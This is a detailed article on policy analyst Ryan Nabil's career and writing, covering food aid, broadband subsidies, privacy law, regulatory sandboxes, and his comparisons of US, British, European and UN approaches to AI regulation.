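# Ryan Nabil: career and writing on technology and AI policy

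## Education, posts and places of publication

Ryan Nabil is a policy analyst who writes about technology regulation, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI), data privacy and telecommunications. He worked at two Washington think tanks. He was a research fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) and, until some time in 2026, directed technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation (NTUF). There he often wrote about regulatory sandboxes and the differences between American, British and European rules for AI.

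A regulatory sandbox is a government programme in which firms test new products for a limited time under close supervision, often with advice or relief from specific rules. For example, a start-up's software might judge loan applicants by their record of paying rent, while local lending rules assume a conventional credit score. The firm would normally have to satisfy every rule before taking on customers, or drop the idea, but in a sandbox the regulator might let it lend to 500 people for a year, with a cap on each loan and monthly reports on defaults and complaints. The firm then applies for an ordinary licence or ends the trial, and the regulator has some evidence on whether the old rule suits the new product. Nabil wrote a study of such programmes in 2022 and later criticised the SANDBOX Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would create a sandbox for AI firms.

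### Education and the order of his posts

Nabil came to technology policy from economics and international affairs. Neither CEI nor the National Taxpayers Union (NTU), the advocacy group that NTUF belongs to, gives years for his education or jobs, but his publications give rough dates for some of them.

| Study or post | Dates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BA in economics, Kenyon College | Unknown | None |
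| Study at Oxford University | Unknown | None |
| American Enterprise Institute (AEI), three years | At least August 2016 to April 2018 | Dated articles with a co-author |
| MA in global affairs, Yale University | Between AEI and CEI | CEI's account of the order |
| Fox International Fellow, Sciences Po, Paris | Before CEI, perhaps overlapping with it | Two accounts that differ |
| Rosenthal Fellow, US Congress | Unknown | NTU's account only |
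| Research fellow, CEI | From about October 2021 or earlier until at least late 2022 | Articles on sandboxes; references to current events |
| Director of technology policy and senior fellow, NTU and NTUF | From July 2023 or earlier until between March and August 2026 | Signed work; his last listed piece; NTU's change of his title |

Nabil's education began with a BA in economics at Kenyon, a liberal arts college in Ohio, and ended with an MA at Yale, for which he studied international relations, international law and quantitative analysis, according to his staff profile at the Competitive Enterprise Institute. That profile and the National Taxpayers Union's profile, *Ryan Nabil*, also list Oxford, but neither gives a degree, a subject or a length of stay.

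At Yale he was managing editor of the *Yale Journal of International Affairs* and a teaching fellow for three courses, on Chinese politics, diplomatic history and data analysis. He also took part in the Stanford US-Russia Forum as a delegate and research fellow. At Sciences Po, the Paris institute of political studies, he researched British and European policy towards China, and how China and Russia approach international and regional organisations. None of this was technology policy, but comparing governments later became his usual method in his work on AI. He speaks English, French, German and Bengali, and has intermediate Chinese and Russian. CEI also lists Hindi.

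CEI and NTU differ slightly on when he held the Paris fellowship. CEI describes it in the present tense, as if he held it alongside his CEI job, while NTU places it before CEI. The most likely explanation is that CEI only partly updated an old text, changing his job there to the past tense but leaving the fellowship in the present. He may well have joined CEI while the fellowship was still running. The Rosenthal fellowship is harder to place because only NTU mentions it, without giving a year or naming a congressional office.

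### Food aid, farm subsidies and Brexit

Before Yale, Nabil worked at AEI, another Washington think tank that favours free markets. According to CEI, he spent three years at AEI and wrote more than three dozen articles, covering the global macroeconomy, financial regulation and agricultural policy. Much of the evidence for when he was there comes from his co-author Vincent Smith, an agricultural economist at Montana State University who directed AEI's agricultural programme. Smith's *Curriculum Vita* lists five pieces written with Nabil, the first from 29 August 2016 and the last from April 2018, a span of about 20 months. The three years could therefore have run from spring 2015 to spring 2018, or from summer 2016 to summer 2019.

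Smith and Nabil's *U.S. Food Aid's Costly Problem* appeared at the start of November 2016 in *Foreign Affairs*, an American foreign-policy magazine and the best known of the four outlets that published these pieces. The article criticized two rules that Congress had imposed on emergency food aid. The 2014 farm bill required the government to buy over 90 percent of the food from American producers. It also required at least half of the aid to travel on ships registered in the United States, a policy called cargo preference. The owners of these ships face no foreign competition for this work, so they can charge more.

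Smith and Nabil write that shipping under cargo preference cost 46 percent more than shipping at internationally competitive rates, a difference of at least $60 million a year. Together with the rule on buying American food, it added as much as $300 million a year to transport costs. On those figures, cargo preference accounts for perhaps a fifth of the waste and the sourcing rule for most of the rest, although Smith gives the article a subtitle that attacks only cargo preference. The $300 million estimate came partly from scholars at AEI, where both men worked, and partly from Cornell University.

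They then compared the United States with Canada, which generally imposed neither requirement. Food for Peace, the largest American programme, spent only 40 percent of its money on food in 2012, while Canada spent about 70 percent of its emergency aid budget on food. The gap suggests that the two rules raise costs, but it may also reflect other differences, such as where each country sends its aid. Aid under cargo preference could also arrive as much as 14 weeks later than food bought in or near the affected region and carried on newer ships. This delay mattered a great deal in Syria, the article's main case.

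The shipping industry defended the policy by arguing that in a war overseas, the Pentagon would need American cargo ships and could not count on foreign ones. Smith and Nabil replied that over the previous five years, more than 80 percent of the food aid under cargo preference had gone on vessels that the Department of Defense considered unsuitable for military use, often because they were too old or too slow. This is a good answer to the argument about ships, but the article does not address the related claim that the policy keeps trained American crews in work. Smith and Nabil concluded that ending both rules could save up to $350 million a year, about 30 percent of the emergency food aid budget, and feed another four to ten million people.

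An earlier article in *The Hill*, a Washington political newspaper, made much the same case but had a third target. According to *U.S. Food Aid Programs Need Reforms To '3 Major Flaws'*, a digest by the health-policy research organisation KFF, the article proposed ending cargo preference, buying food locally or regionally, and stopping "monetization", in which aid groups are given American food and sell it abroad to pay for their projects. KFF names Stephanie Mercier of the Farm Journal Foundation as a third author, but Smith leaves her out of his own list. The remaining joint pieces were an article of January 2017 arguing that $20 billion in farm subsidies did not reach the poor, a second *Hill* article on food aid that October, and a 28-page AEI paper on how Britain should handle its agricultural trade after Brexit.

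It is difficult to judge how much of this was Nabil's own thinking. Smith was the senior author and a specialist who had criticized farm subsidies for years, and he kept writing about cargo preference with other people after Nabil moved on. Still, the articles show the kind of argument Nabil learned to make at AEI. He and Smith looked for a rule that protected existing firms, estimated its cost to taxpayers and cited a foreign country that managed without it.

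The joint work also covers only part of his job. KFF's summary of the *Foreign Affairs* article describes him as a financial economics researcher, while InsideSources' *Ryan Nabil and Vincent H. Smith*, an author note from the same period, describes him as working on the global macroeconomy and agriculture. The financial research connects more obviously to his later work, since the sandboxes he studied at CEI were mostly programmes for financial firms.

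### CEI, NTU and NTUF

Nabil worked in the Center for Technology and Innovation at CEI, a free-market think tank that campaigns against regulation it considers excessive. He was writing about sandboxes by October 2021. *Ryan Nabil*, a note on his RealClearMarkets author page, already gives his CEI title and announces a coming report comparing American and foreign programmes. Two of his opinion articles for CEI refer to privacy laws that Utah and Connecticut had enacted "last month", which places the articles in April and June 2022. A blog post on British internet rules mentions the government of Rishi Sunak, who took office in late October 2022, so Nabil left CEI no earlier than that. By July 2023 he was writing for NTUF.

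During these years he also belonged to a working group on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator. The group was part of the Heritage Foundation's 2025 Presidential Transition Project, widely known as Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next Republican administration. NTU mentions his membership but not what he contributed.

The National Taxpayers Union (NTU) is a taxpayer advocacy group for lower taxes and less public spending, and the National Taxpayers Union Foundation (NTUF) is its affiliated think tank. Nabil worked for both. NTU calls him its former director, while the Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *Ryan Nabil*, gives the same title but names NTUF as his employer. Both organizations published his writing, with letters to Congress often coming from NTU and submissions to regulators from NTUF.

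Analysts at such organisations spend much of their time on documents that few people outside government read. A regulatory comment is a written submission to a government body that has asked the public for views on a rule or policy. A US agency planning a new rule normally publishes a proposal and accepts comments from anyone until a deadline; it must then respond to the significant points before making the rule final. Nabil wrote such comments for CEI to the Federal Trade Commission on commercial surveillance and to Ofcom, the British telecommunications regulator, on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Organisations also write to Congress about bills, usually stating which provisions they support, which they oppose and what they would change. Issue briefs and policy papers are short pieces of research for officials and their staff, and opinion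 articles present the same arguments to newspaper readers.

National Taxpayers Union's *Publications : Ryan Nabil* lists five letters, four opinion articles, three blog posts, a policy paper and a press statement from January to October 2024. Half of these 14 items concerned data privacy or children's safety online, and only one had AI in its title, an article on the United Nations and global AI governance. He also continued to write about his older subjects, with opinion articles on housing costs, on a supermarket merger, and against both protectionism and military adventurism. AI later made up a larger share of his work, accounting for two of his eight pieces from April 2025 to March 2026 in *Center for Emerging Technologies*, National Taxpayers Union's list of its technology work. Both were about federal AI policy.

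The last of those eight is a letter of 5 March 2026 on the KIDS Act, a bill on children's use of online platforms. Everything later on the list is by other people, and by August 2026 NTU had changed his title to former director. He probably left between those two dates, though it could have been a little earlier if NTU was slow to update its website. NTU's profile gives no reason for his departure. No later post for him was known by early December 2026.

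### Where he published

Most of his articles for general readers appeared on the politics and policy opinion pages of *The Hill*, the RealClear sites and InsideSources, which distributes opinion articles to newspapers. CEI and NTU also list *The Washington Post*, and CEI says he wrote for it while at AEI, but neither gives a title or a date.

Nabil has also written for foreign-policy outlets, including *Foreign Affairs*, the American magazine *The National Interest*, and the *Yale Journal of International Affairs*, where he was also an editor. The Australian Institute of International Affairs has an author page for him from his time at NTUF, so he kept writing for this readership after he moved into technology policy. His one law journal article, published in 2024, compared the AI rules of several countries.

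NTU counts more than fifty opinion articles, other articles and blog posts in total. That figure looks out of date, because CEI counted more than three dozen articles published before he arrived at Yale, and that count excludes his work at CEI and NTU.

The rest of his work is on his employers' websites. It includes his CEI studies and regulatory comments, which show his reasoning best because they set out the evidence and the exact changes he wanted, while an opinion article has room only for a conclusion and a few supporting facts. But his employers published these studies and comments under their own names and in support of positions they already held, so a reader cannot always tell Nabil's views from those of CEI or NTU.

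## At the Competitive Enterprise Institute: broadband, sandboxes and federal AI research

Nabil worked on telecommunications, data privacy and financial sandboxes before he turned to AI. Footnotes in his later submissions cite two articles he wrote in spring 2021. In one, he argued that a return to net neutrality would slow the adoption of 5G mobile networks. The other was about expanding broadband access without spending $100 billion. CEI lists three studies under his name, on broadband subsidies, sandboxes and federal AI research, and he probably wrote them in that order.

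### Broadband subsidies and privacy law

The broadband report dealt with the Universal Service Fund, which Congress created in 1996 to make phone and internet service affordable across the country. Telecommunications carriers pay for the fund and may pass the cost on to their customers. Its largest part, the high-cost program, subsidises companies that serve thinly populated areas. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's press release *Reforms to Universal Service Fund Will Allow the FCC to Cut Taxpayer*, Nabil wanted to phase this program out because two recent laws had already provided large sums for broadband. He proposed keeping but reforming the programs for consumers, schools and libraries, and paying for them from the federal budget instead of a surcharge. He continued to argue for changes to the fund at NTUF. Nabil (2025), in *Comments of National Taxpayers Union Foundation*,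 calculated that the high-cost program took $4.32 billion of the $8.12 billion that the fund paid out in 2023. By then he was asking the FCC to end the program or at least scale it down significantly, and to move money towards households that could not afford a connection. The Supreme Court upheld the fund's constitutionality in June 2025, as Figliola (2025) notes in *The Universal Service Fund and Related FCC Broadband Programs*, so any reform is up to Congress and the FCC.

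His broadband work probably explains why he was in Project 2025's working group on the FCC. National Taxpayers Union lists the group among several technology policy groups he joined, but it gives no dates and doesn't credit him with any text, so there is no basis for attributing any of the project's proposals to him.

Nabil compared US privacy law with foreign laws in two 2022 articles, *How Congress Can Build the Right Data Privacy Framework* in RealClearPolicy and a piece for *The Hill* that the Competitive Enterprise Institute reposted as *Congress can prevent an over-regulated US digital economy. Here's how*. He pointed out that the European Union, Japan and Canada each had a general privacy law, while Congress had legislated only for particular sectors, such as education and finance. States were filling the gaps with conflicting rules. In California, Colorado and Connecticut, a company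 "sells" personal data if it gets anything valuable in return, while in Utah and Virginia it must get money. Two companies that swapped customer lists could therefore be selling data in Colorado but not in Utah.

Nabil wanted a federal privacy law that would override state privacy laws. Its rules would be strictest for sensitive data used in critical services such as surgery and banking, and lightest for data such as a customer's Netflix viewing. He opposed copying the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which he thought had improved privacy but raised costs for European start-ups. He also warned that fifty separate state laws could cost the economy over $1 trillion in a decade. But he did not estimate the cost of complying with a federal law, so the figure does not show how much businesses would save.

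### The 2022 sandbox study

*How Regulatory Sandbox Programs Can Promote Technological Innovation and Consumer Welfare*, Nabil's CEI study of August 2022, counts the firms that sandboxes had attracted in the United States and abroad. He cited it in his work of 2023, 2024 and 2025. He and a research assistant used public information and correspondence with regulators, and finished collecting data in November 2021. For foreign programmes they also used a 2020 World Bank survey. The study was meant as a short version of a longer report due in autumn 2022, but CEI's list of his work does not include that report.

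| Sandbox | Year opened | Firms admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | 2016 | 223 |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | 2016 | 150 |
| South Korea, financial regulators | 2019 | 118 |
| Utah Supreme Court, legal services | 2020 | 31 |
| Hawaii, digital currency | 2020 | 16 |
| Australia, two successive programmes | 2016 and 2020 | 15 |
| Arizona, financial technology | 2018 | 11 |
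| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 2019 | 3 |
| West Virginia, financial technology | 2020 | 1 |
| Eleven other state programmes for finance, insurance or property | 2019 to 2021 | 0 |

Hawaii, Arizona and West Virginia were the only states whose financial technology ("fintech") sandboxes had admitted any firms. Together with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that regulates consumer lending, they had admitted 31, the same number as Utah's legal sandbox alone. Nabil gives a total of 178 for the United Kingdom, but 150 is a fairer figure because 28 of those firms were in a "digital sandbox" that supplied artificial test data and no relief from any rule.

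Nabil put much of the blame on the division of authority among regulators. Most American financial rules are federal, and a state cannot waive them or stop a federal agency from suing a firm. Authority is also split among the federal agencies. In an example he borrowed from the law professor Hilary Allen, a firm offering automated investment advice could answer to both the CFPB and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If it added banking products, it could also answer to the Federal Reserve, two more federal agencies and state banking regulators. A waiver from the CFPB would cover only the CFPB's own rules, and joining its sandbox might draw the attention of the other regulators.

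Some states also made entry harder than it needed to be. Wyoming required applicants to have a physical presence in the state beyond a registered office, and Utah's fintech sandbox let firms serve only Utah residents. Arizona and Hawaii were more flexible towards firms from elsewhere. In an article that February, *State Lawmakers Need to Make Regulatory Sandboxes a Success* (2022), Nabil had already urged states to admit non-resident and foreign companies.

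Divided regulators cannot explain why Hawaii had 16 firms and Nevada none, since both states are under the same federal agencies, though they may explain why American sandboxes did badly as a group. Residency rules might explain the difference, but the study compares only a few states on this point. Or Hawaii may have had more to offer. Its sandbox let digital currency companies operate without a money transmitter licence, so firms knew what they would gain. Nevada had received one application by September 2021, and rejected it because the product fell outside the regulator's remit. Some of the empty sandboxes had opened only that year.

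The foreign figures are also a problem for Nabil's argument, because they suggest that having a single national regulator is not enough to attract many firms to a sandbox. He says Australia's regulator can give broader relief than the CFPB can, but the country's two sandboxes had admitted fewer firms in five years than Hawaii's had in under two. Singapore, which he often praises, had two programmes with four firms each.

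Utah's legal sandbox is better evidence for his case. From August 2020, the state's Supreme Court let firms owned by non-lawyers, and some businesses that were not law firms, help people with tasks such as filling in marriage and immigration forms. In *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, Nabil (2025) attributed the response to the sandbox to clear eligibility rules, broad admission and steady contact with the regulator. The court's authority probably mattered at least as much. It regulates lawyers in Utah, so it could waive the rules that had kept these firms out, whereas no state could waive most financial rules.

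Most of Nabil's recommendations in 2022 were meant to work around the divisions between regulators. He proposed that firms admitted to a state sandbox could automatically enter the CFPB's program, and that states could recognise each other's sandboxes and those of foreign regulators. The CFPB could also sign agreements with the SEC and the main regulator of national banks, under which they would take no action against sandbox firms that met set conditions. He opposed fixed limits on the length of a test or the value of transactions, preferring that regulators decide case by case. His advice to accept applications year-round instead of in batches fits his data poorly, because Hawaii, apparently the only state to use batches, had the most fintech participants.

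The study mainly measures how many firms entered sandboxes. It has no figures on how many products survived the test, how many customers complained or which rules changed as a result, although Nabil calls sandboxes "a generally safe policy tool". He was more careful about numbers in his law journal article, *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (2024), but warned only that having many sandboxes does not show that a country's programmes have promoted innovation or reform. He still treated difficulty attracting participants as a sign of a poor sandbox.

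In the study, Nabil was right to expect little from the CFPB's sandbox and related programmes unless a later administration changed course. The agency had called them ineffective in May 2022. The sandbox expired that September, and under President Trump the CFPB said in early 2025 that it would take applications again.

### Net neutrality in Britain

Nabil soon proposed a sandbox for another industry. The British regulator Ofcom was reviewing how it applied the net neutrality rules that the UK had kept after leaving the EU. In *Ofcom Consultation* (2023), Nabil suggested a sandbox for "specialised services", such as remote surgery and driverless vehicles, which need faster or more reliable connections than ordinary browsing. The sandbox would let Ofcom see how these services worked in practice before writing detailed rules for them. He signed the submission as a CEI research fellow on 13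 January 2023.

Much of the submission is about zero-rating, where a provider does not count the use of certain apps or sites towards a customer's data allowance. Critics say this steers people towards the favoured services. Nabil thought the effect would be small because few people were running out of data. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of British customers with at least 10 gigabytes a month, or no limit, rose from 32 to 53 percent. Of those with a limit, only 8 percent used more than 90 percent of it. If so, few people would gain much from free data either. Nabil answered that the gains would go mostly to poorer customers on small plans, which is plausible, but he had no figures for those customers.

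He preferred Ofcom's plans to the stricter approach of the EU, where court rulings in 2021 had effectively ended zero-rating for selected content. In a Competitive Enterprise Institute blog post, *How the UK Can Reform Net Neutrality Regulations and Promote Innovation*, he added that American broadband had thrived under looser rules, but he offered no evidence there that the rules were the reason.

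Ofcom's *Statement* (2022) page dates the final decision to 26 October 2023. Ofcom announced that the new guidance lets providers sell premium packages, develop specialised services and offer most kinds of zero-rating. Nabil had supported all of this, but Ofcom had proposed it before he wrote, and its announcement did not mention a sandbox. He also wanted a larger change, replacing the underlying regulation, which Parliament would have had to make. Figueiredo (2025), in *UK Internet providers not taking advantage of softer rules, regulator says*, reported that Ofcom had found no major changes in what providers were doing by January 2025. The old guidance may have restricted them less than Nabil supposed.

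### The federal AI research plan

Nabil's first substantial work on AI was about research funding. The National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan sets priorities for federally funded AI research and does not regulate companies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led work on the first version in 2016 and an update in 2019. In early 2022 it asked the public how to revise the plan again. One reply, the *RFI Response* (2022) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made 15 recommendations.

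Nabil made five recommendations in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Strategies to Improve the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The report has no date, but he mentions a Spanish sandbox launched in June 2022 and discusses the 2019 plan as the current one, so he wrote it between June 2022 and May 2023, when a new plan came out.

Nabil wanted the government to track which agencies, universities and fields produced the best results from their grants, while accepting that some long-term projects would need years to show any. He also wanted agencies to publish more data in a form suitable for training AI, such as climate records and non-confidential data from space missions. To protect privacy, they would release only data that the government's security classification rated low-risk and meant for public use. As an example of the costs that smaller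 developers face, he cited the $25 million spent on hardware for AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go, though the price of hardware supports sharing computers more than sharing data.

Nabil also asked for regular reviews of AI policy abroad. He thought the United States could learn from French, British and Chinese efforts to bring AI researchers together with researchers in other disciplines, although he warned that foreign experience might not transfer. He wanted the United States to avoid what he saw as a European mistake, a general demand that AI systems be transparent about how they reach their results. He cited Deep Patient, a program that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had trained on the records of 700,000 patients. It predicted disease better than comparable systems, but its designers could not explain how. Nabil would put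 transparency ahead of accuracy only in a few areas, such as criminal justice and hiring.

Nabil worried that a legal duty to explain every system would keep useful ones like Deep Patient off the market. But the federal plan treated transparency as a research goal, not a legal requirement. Such research might eventually let doctors see why a program like Deep Patient had flagged someone, and notice when it was wrong. It could reduce the conflict between accuracy and transparency that worried him.

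The other two recommendations were to take more concrete steps to involve companies and universities, and to create a federal AI sandbox, which was Nabil's main proposal for involving them. He suggested changing the financial model to offer participants computing power for the length of the test, since a university that never intends to sell its software gains little from a waiver. He would limit entry to systems with a well-defined task, such as translation or medical diagnosis, and to projects that could show progress in one or two years. A sandbox might also have a theme, such as software that understands heavily accented speech or speech in a noisy room. Because an AI product can fall under several agencies, the problem of divided regulators would return. Nabil asked for a legal framework to settle who supervised what, but did not say which agency should be in charge.

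In May 2023, the government replaced the 2019 plan with the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*. The update kept the earlier strategies and added a ninth, on international collaboration in AI research. Nabil was also interested in other countries, but he had called for studying their policies rather than for joint research, and there is no sign that his report influenced the change.

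In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked the public how to rewrite that version. According to NITRD, the federal office that published the request, the new plan was to cover the next three to five years and maintain American dominance in AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, replied in *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the plan had always reflected the priorities of the administration in office.

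## Comparing AI rules across countries, 2023 to 2024

After moving to NTUF, Nabil turned to AI in his longer work. Between June and December 2023, as governments were deciding how to regulate the technology, he sent advice to the British government, the White House and the United Nations. Most of it compared the EU's approach with Britain's. The EU was drafting the AI Act, a single law that sets duties according to a system's risk class, while Britain planned to leave AI to each industry's existing regulators. Nabil had opposed the EU's draft since August 2021, when he wrote in *The National Interest* that it went too far. His longest work on AI, a law journal article about sandboxes, followed in 2024.

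### The British and European models

In July 2023, Nabil answered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's request for views on national AI priorities with *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Regulation* (Nabil, 2023). He advised Congress not to rush into a comprehensive AI law and to learn from Britain instead. The British government had published five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions) for regulators to apply in their own fields without a new statute. The EU's draft AI Act sorted systems into four classes by risk. It banned uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, and required high-risk systems to pass an assessment before sale. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, had to meet transparency requirements, while the lowest-risk systems, such as spam filters, had only a code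 of conduct.

Nabil thought these classes were too coarse, and used a nuclear power plant to show why. An AI system that optimises the plant's operations carries significant risk, while one that looks for minor cosmetic flaws carries much less. A British regulator could treat the two differently, but Nabil believed the EU would hold both to the same standard because both were part of critical infrastructure.

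The example is a good argument for judging a system by its use, but it misdescribes the AI Act. For critical infrastructure, even the 2021 draft covered only AI that served as a safety component, so a scanner for cosmetic flaws would normally fall outside the high-risk class. The final law also exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. If engineers relied on the scanner to tell scratches from cracks, however, it would serve a safety function and might deserve the stricter rules.

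His example of online language exams was stronger. These exams are often much cheaper than traditional tests but would face the same requirements as AI for medical diagnosis. Still, a university place or a visa can depend on a language exam, so it is not obviously low-risk.

He also objected that lawmakers cannot predict which uses will be dangerous, so a fixed list of high-risk uses would soon be out of date. Few people in 2018, for example, could have foreseen ChatGPT. He preferred Britain's plan for a central body to monitor risks across the economy. In his American version, officials, outside experts and company representatives would identify new risks and tell Congress which regulator should deal with them.

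Nabil admitted that the British model could have the same problem of divided regulators as American financial sandboxes, because each regulator might apply the principles differently. He therefore wanted Congress to write the principles and coordination arrangements into law, but leave the detailed rules to regulators, who would have a legal duty to consider innovation. That December, *NTUF Comments to OMB on AI Governance* (Nabil, 2023) responded to a draft White House memorandum on how federal agencies should use AI.

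In the 2024 article, Nabil attributed the difference between the two models partly to legal tradition. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts develop much of the law case by case, so regulators and judges can work out how a general statute applies to a new technology. Civil-law countries, including most of continental Europe, rely more on detailed rules written in advance. He thought Americans who feared falling behind the EU were mistaken, because having an AI law does not make a country a leader in AI, and a law that suits European traditions may not suit American ones.

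His own examples weaken this argument. Japan and Switzerland are civil-law countries, yet he praised both for regulating AI lightly. Colorado, a common-law state, passed a law on high-risk AI systems in May 2024. Legal tradition may affect how a country writes its rules, but political choice seems to matter more. The EU's AI Act needed the approval of a qualified majority of member-state governments and of the European Parliament. In the 2023 comments, he had wrongly claimed that it needed the unanimous approval of all 27 member states, which would help explain why the EU preferred one big law to several smaller ones.

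### A global agency for AI

That autumn, Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* argued against creating a single global agency for AI. The essay grew out of a letter to Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology. Gill and Secretary-General António Guterres both supported such an agency. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

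Nabil thought it was misleading to compare AI to nuclear technology. Nuclear power depends on reactors, fissile material and often secret knowledge, and a handful of governments dominate it. AI depends more on data, algorithms and expertise that are easier to get, and private companies develop much of it. Governments also broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, while experts still disagree about the long-term risks of AI. An AI agency with a vague mandate would therefore struggle to decide what to prevent. It would also have to deal with problems as different as autonomous weapons, facial recognition by repressive governments and poor countries' lack of access to AI.

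His point about agreement is stronger than his claim that the AI field is easy to enter, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that the most advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of countries and companies. Inspectors could focus on those companies, particularly since training the largest models takes many specialised chips.

Nabil wanted the UN to run AI projects within its existing bodies instead of creating a new agency. Expert working groups would identify the areas where the UN had an advantage. The UN could then write voluntary frameworks, help developing countries assess risks, and expand its work on technical standards through the International Telecommunication Union. He did not rule out new institutions in the long term. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which has regulatory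 power.

Nabil was more dismissive of AI safety concerns in July 2023 than in the UN essay. He told OSTP that threats to human existence from superintelligent AI were "overhyped" and that such systems were at least several decades away. His footnote cited only news reports about people who feared these threats, and no evidence on timing. In the essay, he wrote that the long-term risks were unclear and disputed, and that the UN should address clearer risks first.

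He named autonomous weapons as a major risk of AI, but advised the UN to concentrate on civilian uses because the military powers disagreed so strongly. As evidence he cited the vote in late 2023 on the UN's first resolution about such weapons. By his count, only 13 countries voted against it or abstained, but they included several with large armed forces. India and Russia were among the five that voted against it, and China, Israel and Turkey were among the eight that abstained. Starting with civilian uses might help the UN build expertise, but it would postpone work on one of the most serious dangers he identified.

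### Four ways to organise an AI sandbox

The 2024 article *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* discusses which regulators should run a government's AI sandbox. This question mostly did not arise with the earlier financial sandboxes, because financial technology belongs to one industry, while companies use AI in nearly every industry. Nabil took four possible models from a 2023 British government policy paper.

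| Model | Nabil's example | His view |
|---|---|---|
| One sector, one regulator | Financial services in Britain or Australia | A good first pilot |
| Many sectors, one regulator | Spain's AI sandbox | A good first pilot, though the regulator may lack expertise in particular industries |
| One sector, several regulators | Britain's planned pilot; financial services in the United States | Harder to coordinate |
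| Many sectors, several regulators | The planned expansion of Britain's pilot | Suits many AI products, but is better left until later |

Nabil recommended that governments begin with a single regulator and add others as they learn. Britain planned to start with several, and four of its regulators were already testing a joint service. He pointed out that the right group of regulators depends on the product. A sandbox for driverless cars, for example, would need the transport department, which was not among the four.

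He also wanted most large countries to have both a general sandbox and some specialised ones. A general sandbox has room for only a few projects from each industry, too few for a regulator to learn what rules that industry needs. The Swiss canton of Zurich had chosen narrow themes, such as automated grading, smart parking and drone inspection of infrastructure, and gave participants data as well as legal advice. Norway's data protection authority offered advice but no regulatory waivers, and shared what it had learned with other companies and policymakers. It judged that the sandbox had improved its own understanding of AI law.

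For American states, Nabil suggested fields in which they already had most of the authority. His first choice was legal services, where Utah had succeeded and where AI could now fill in many routine forms. He wrote that 92 percent of low-income Americans lacked adequate help with civil legal problems, but the survey he cited had found that low-income Americans lacked adequate help for 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. The shortage is real, but he overstated it, and his conclusion went further by extending the claim to more than 90 percent of all Americans.

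### Regulatory privilege

A sandbox can be unfair to the firms it leaves out. If two companies sell software for checking mortgage applications, and only one gets a year's exemption from a law requiring a person to review every decision, that company can charge less and tell investors that it works closely with the regulator, while its competitor bears the full cost of the rule. Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, called this advantage "regulatory privilege" in 2020. Nabil adopted the term and warned that in countries with weak courts or widespread corruption, such as Russia, well-connected firms could use a sandbox to entrench themselves.

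Nabil proposed that a regulator waive a rule only after identifying what is wrong with it, and that the government change the rule for every similar firm if the test goes well. In the mortgage example, the review requirement would eventually apply to both companies or to neither. He also wanted exemptions to end after a limited time. Norway's tests ran for three to six months, and the French data protection authority gave participants six months of support. As in 2022, Nabil wanted regulators to set the exact period, now guided by a recommended range, with similar products getting similar periods. He said regulators should choose participants by clear criteria, and Zurich and Spain had each published 11, although Zurich kept its minimum score secret.

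Most of this depends on the government changing the rule. A test might last six months, while amending a statute could take years and is usually beyond the sandbox regulator's power. In the meantime, the regulator must either extend the exemption, which prolongs the company's advantage over firms outside the sandbox, or withdraw a product that has tested well. Nabil did not say which he would prefer. He also wanted sandboxes to offer enough relief to attract companies, but more relief increases that advantage.

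### Relief from rules in the EU's sandboxes

Nabil had made much of his argument about Europe in October 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, in *Reforming the European Union's Proposed AI Regulatory Sandbox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He criticized the Act's sandboxes for offering no relief from any rule, giving innovation a low priority and being too general. He added that a proposed ban on moving sandbox data out of the EU would keep foreign firms away.

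Nabil cited companies' muted interest in the sandbox that Spain had launched in June 2022 as evidence that they wanted relief. It was too early to judge their interest, because Spain did not issue the decree governing the sandbox until November 2023 and opened it to projects only in 2025.

Nabil was more positive in 2024. The final Act required every member state to set up or join a sandbox, whereas the first draft had only encouraged them to. He welcomed this change, the greater emphasis on innovation and small businesses, and the rules on consent and data protection. He also liked the requirement that national authorities report each year on what they had learned and, where necessary, suggest changes to the Act. But he wrote that the EU's sandboxes appeared to provide "no such relief" as exemptions or faster registration, and that this could limit companies' interest.

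This complaint fits the Commission's 2021 draft better than the final law, which Nabil was discussing in 2024. Under the final text, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act* reproduces, participants face no administrative fines if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, though they must still pay for any damage they cause to others. The 2021 draft had no such protection from fines. Nabil cites Article 57 repeatedly but never mentions the paragraph that contains this protection.

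The protection from fines may have little effect in practice, because most of the Act's duties apply only once a system is on the market, and sandbox tests usually take place before then. It could matter more under other laws, which it also covers when the authorities responsible for them help supervise the test.

Participants may also save time, because they leave with a report that authorities must take into account when assessing the system's compliance with the Act. Ruschemeier (2025) notes in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes* that the report creates no presumption of compliance. This benefit is fairly close to the faster registration that Nabil counted as relief. He was right, however, that national authorities cannot waive the Act's main requirements, and such waivers were what he most wanted from a sandbox.

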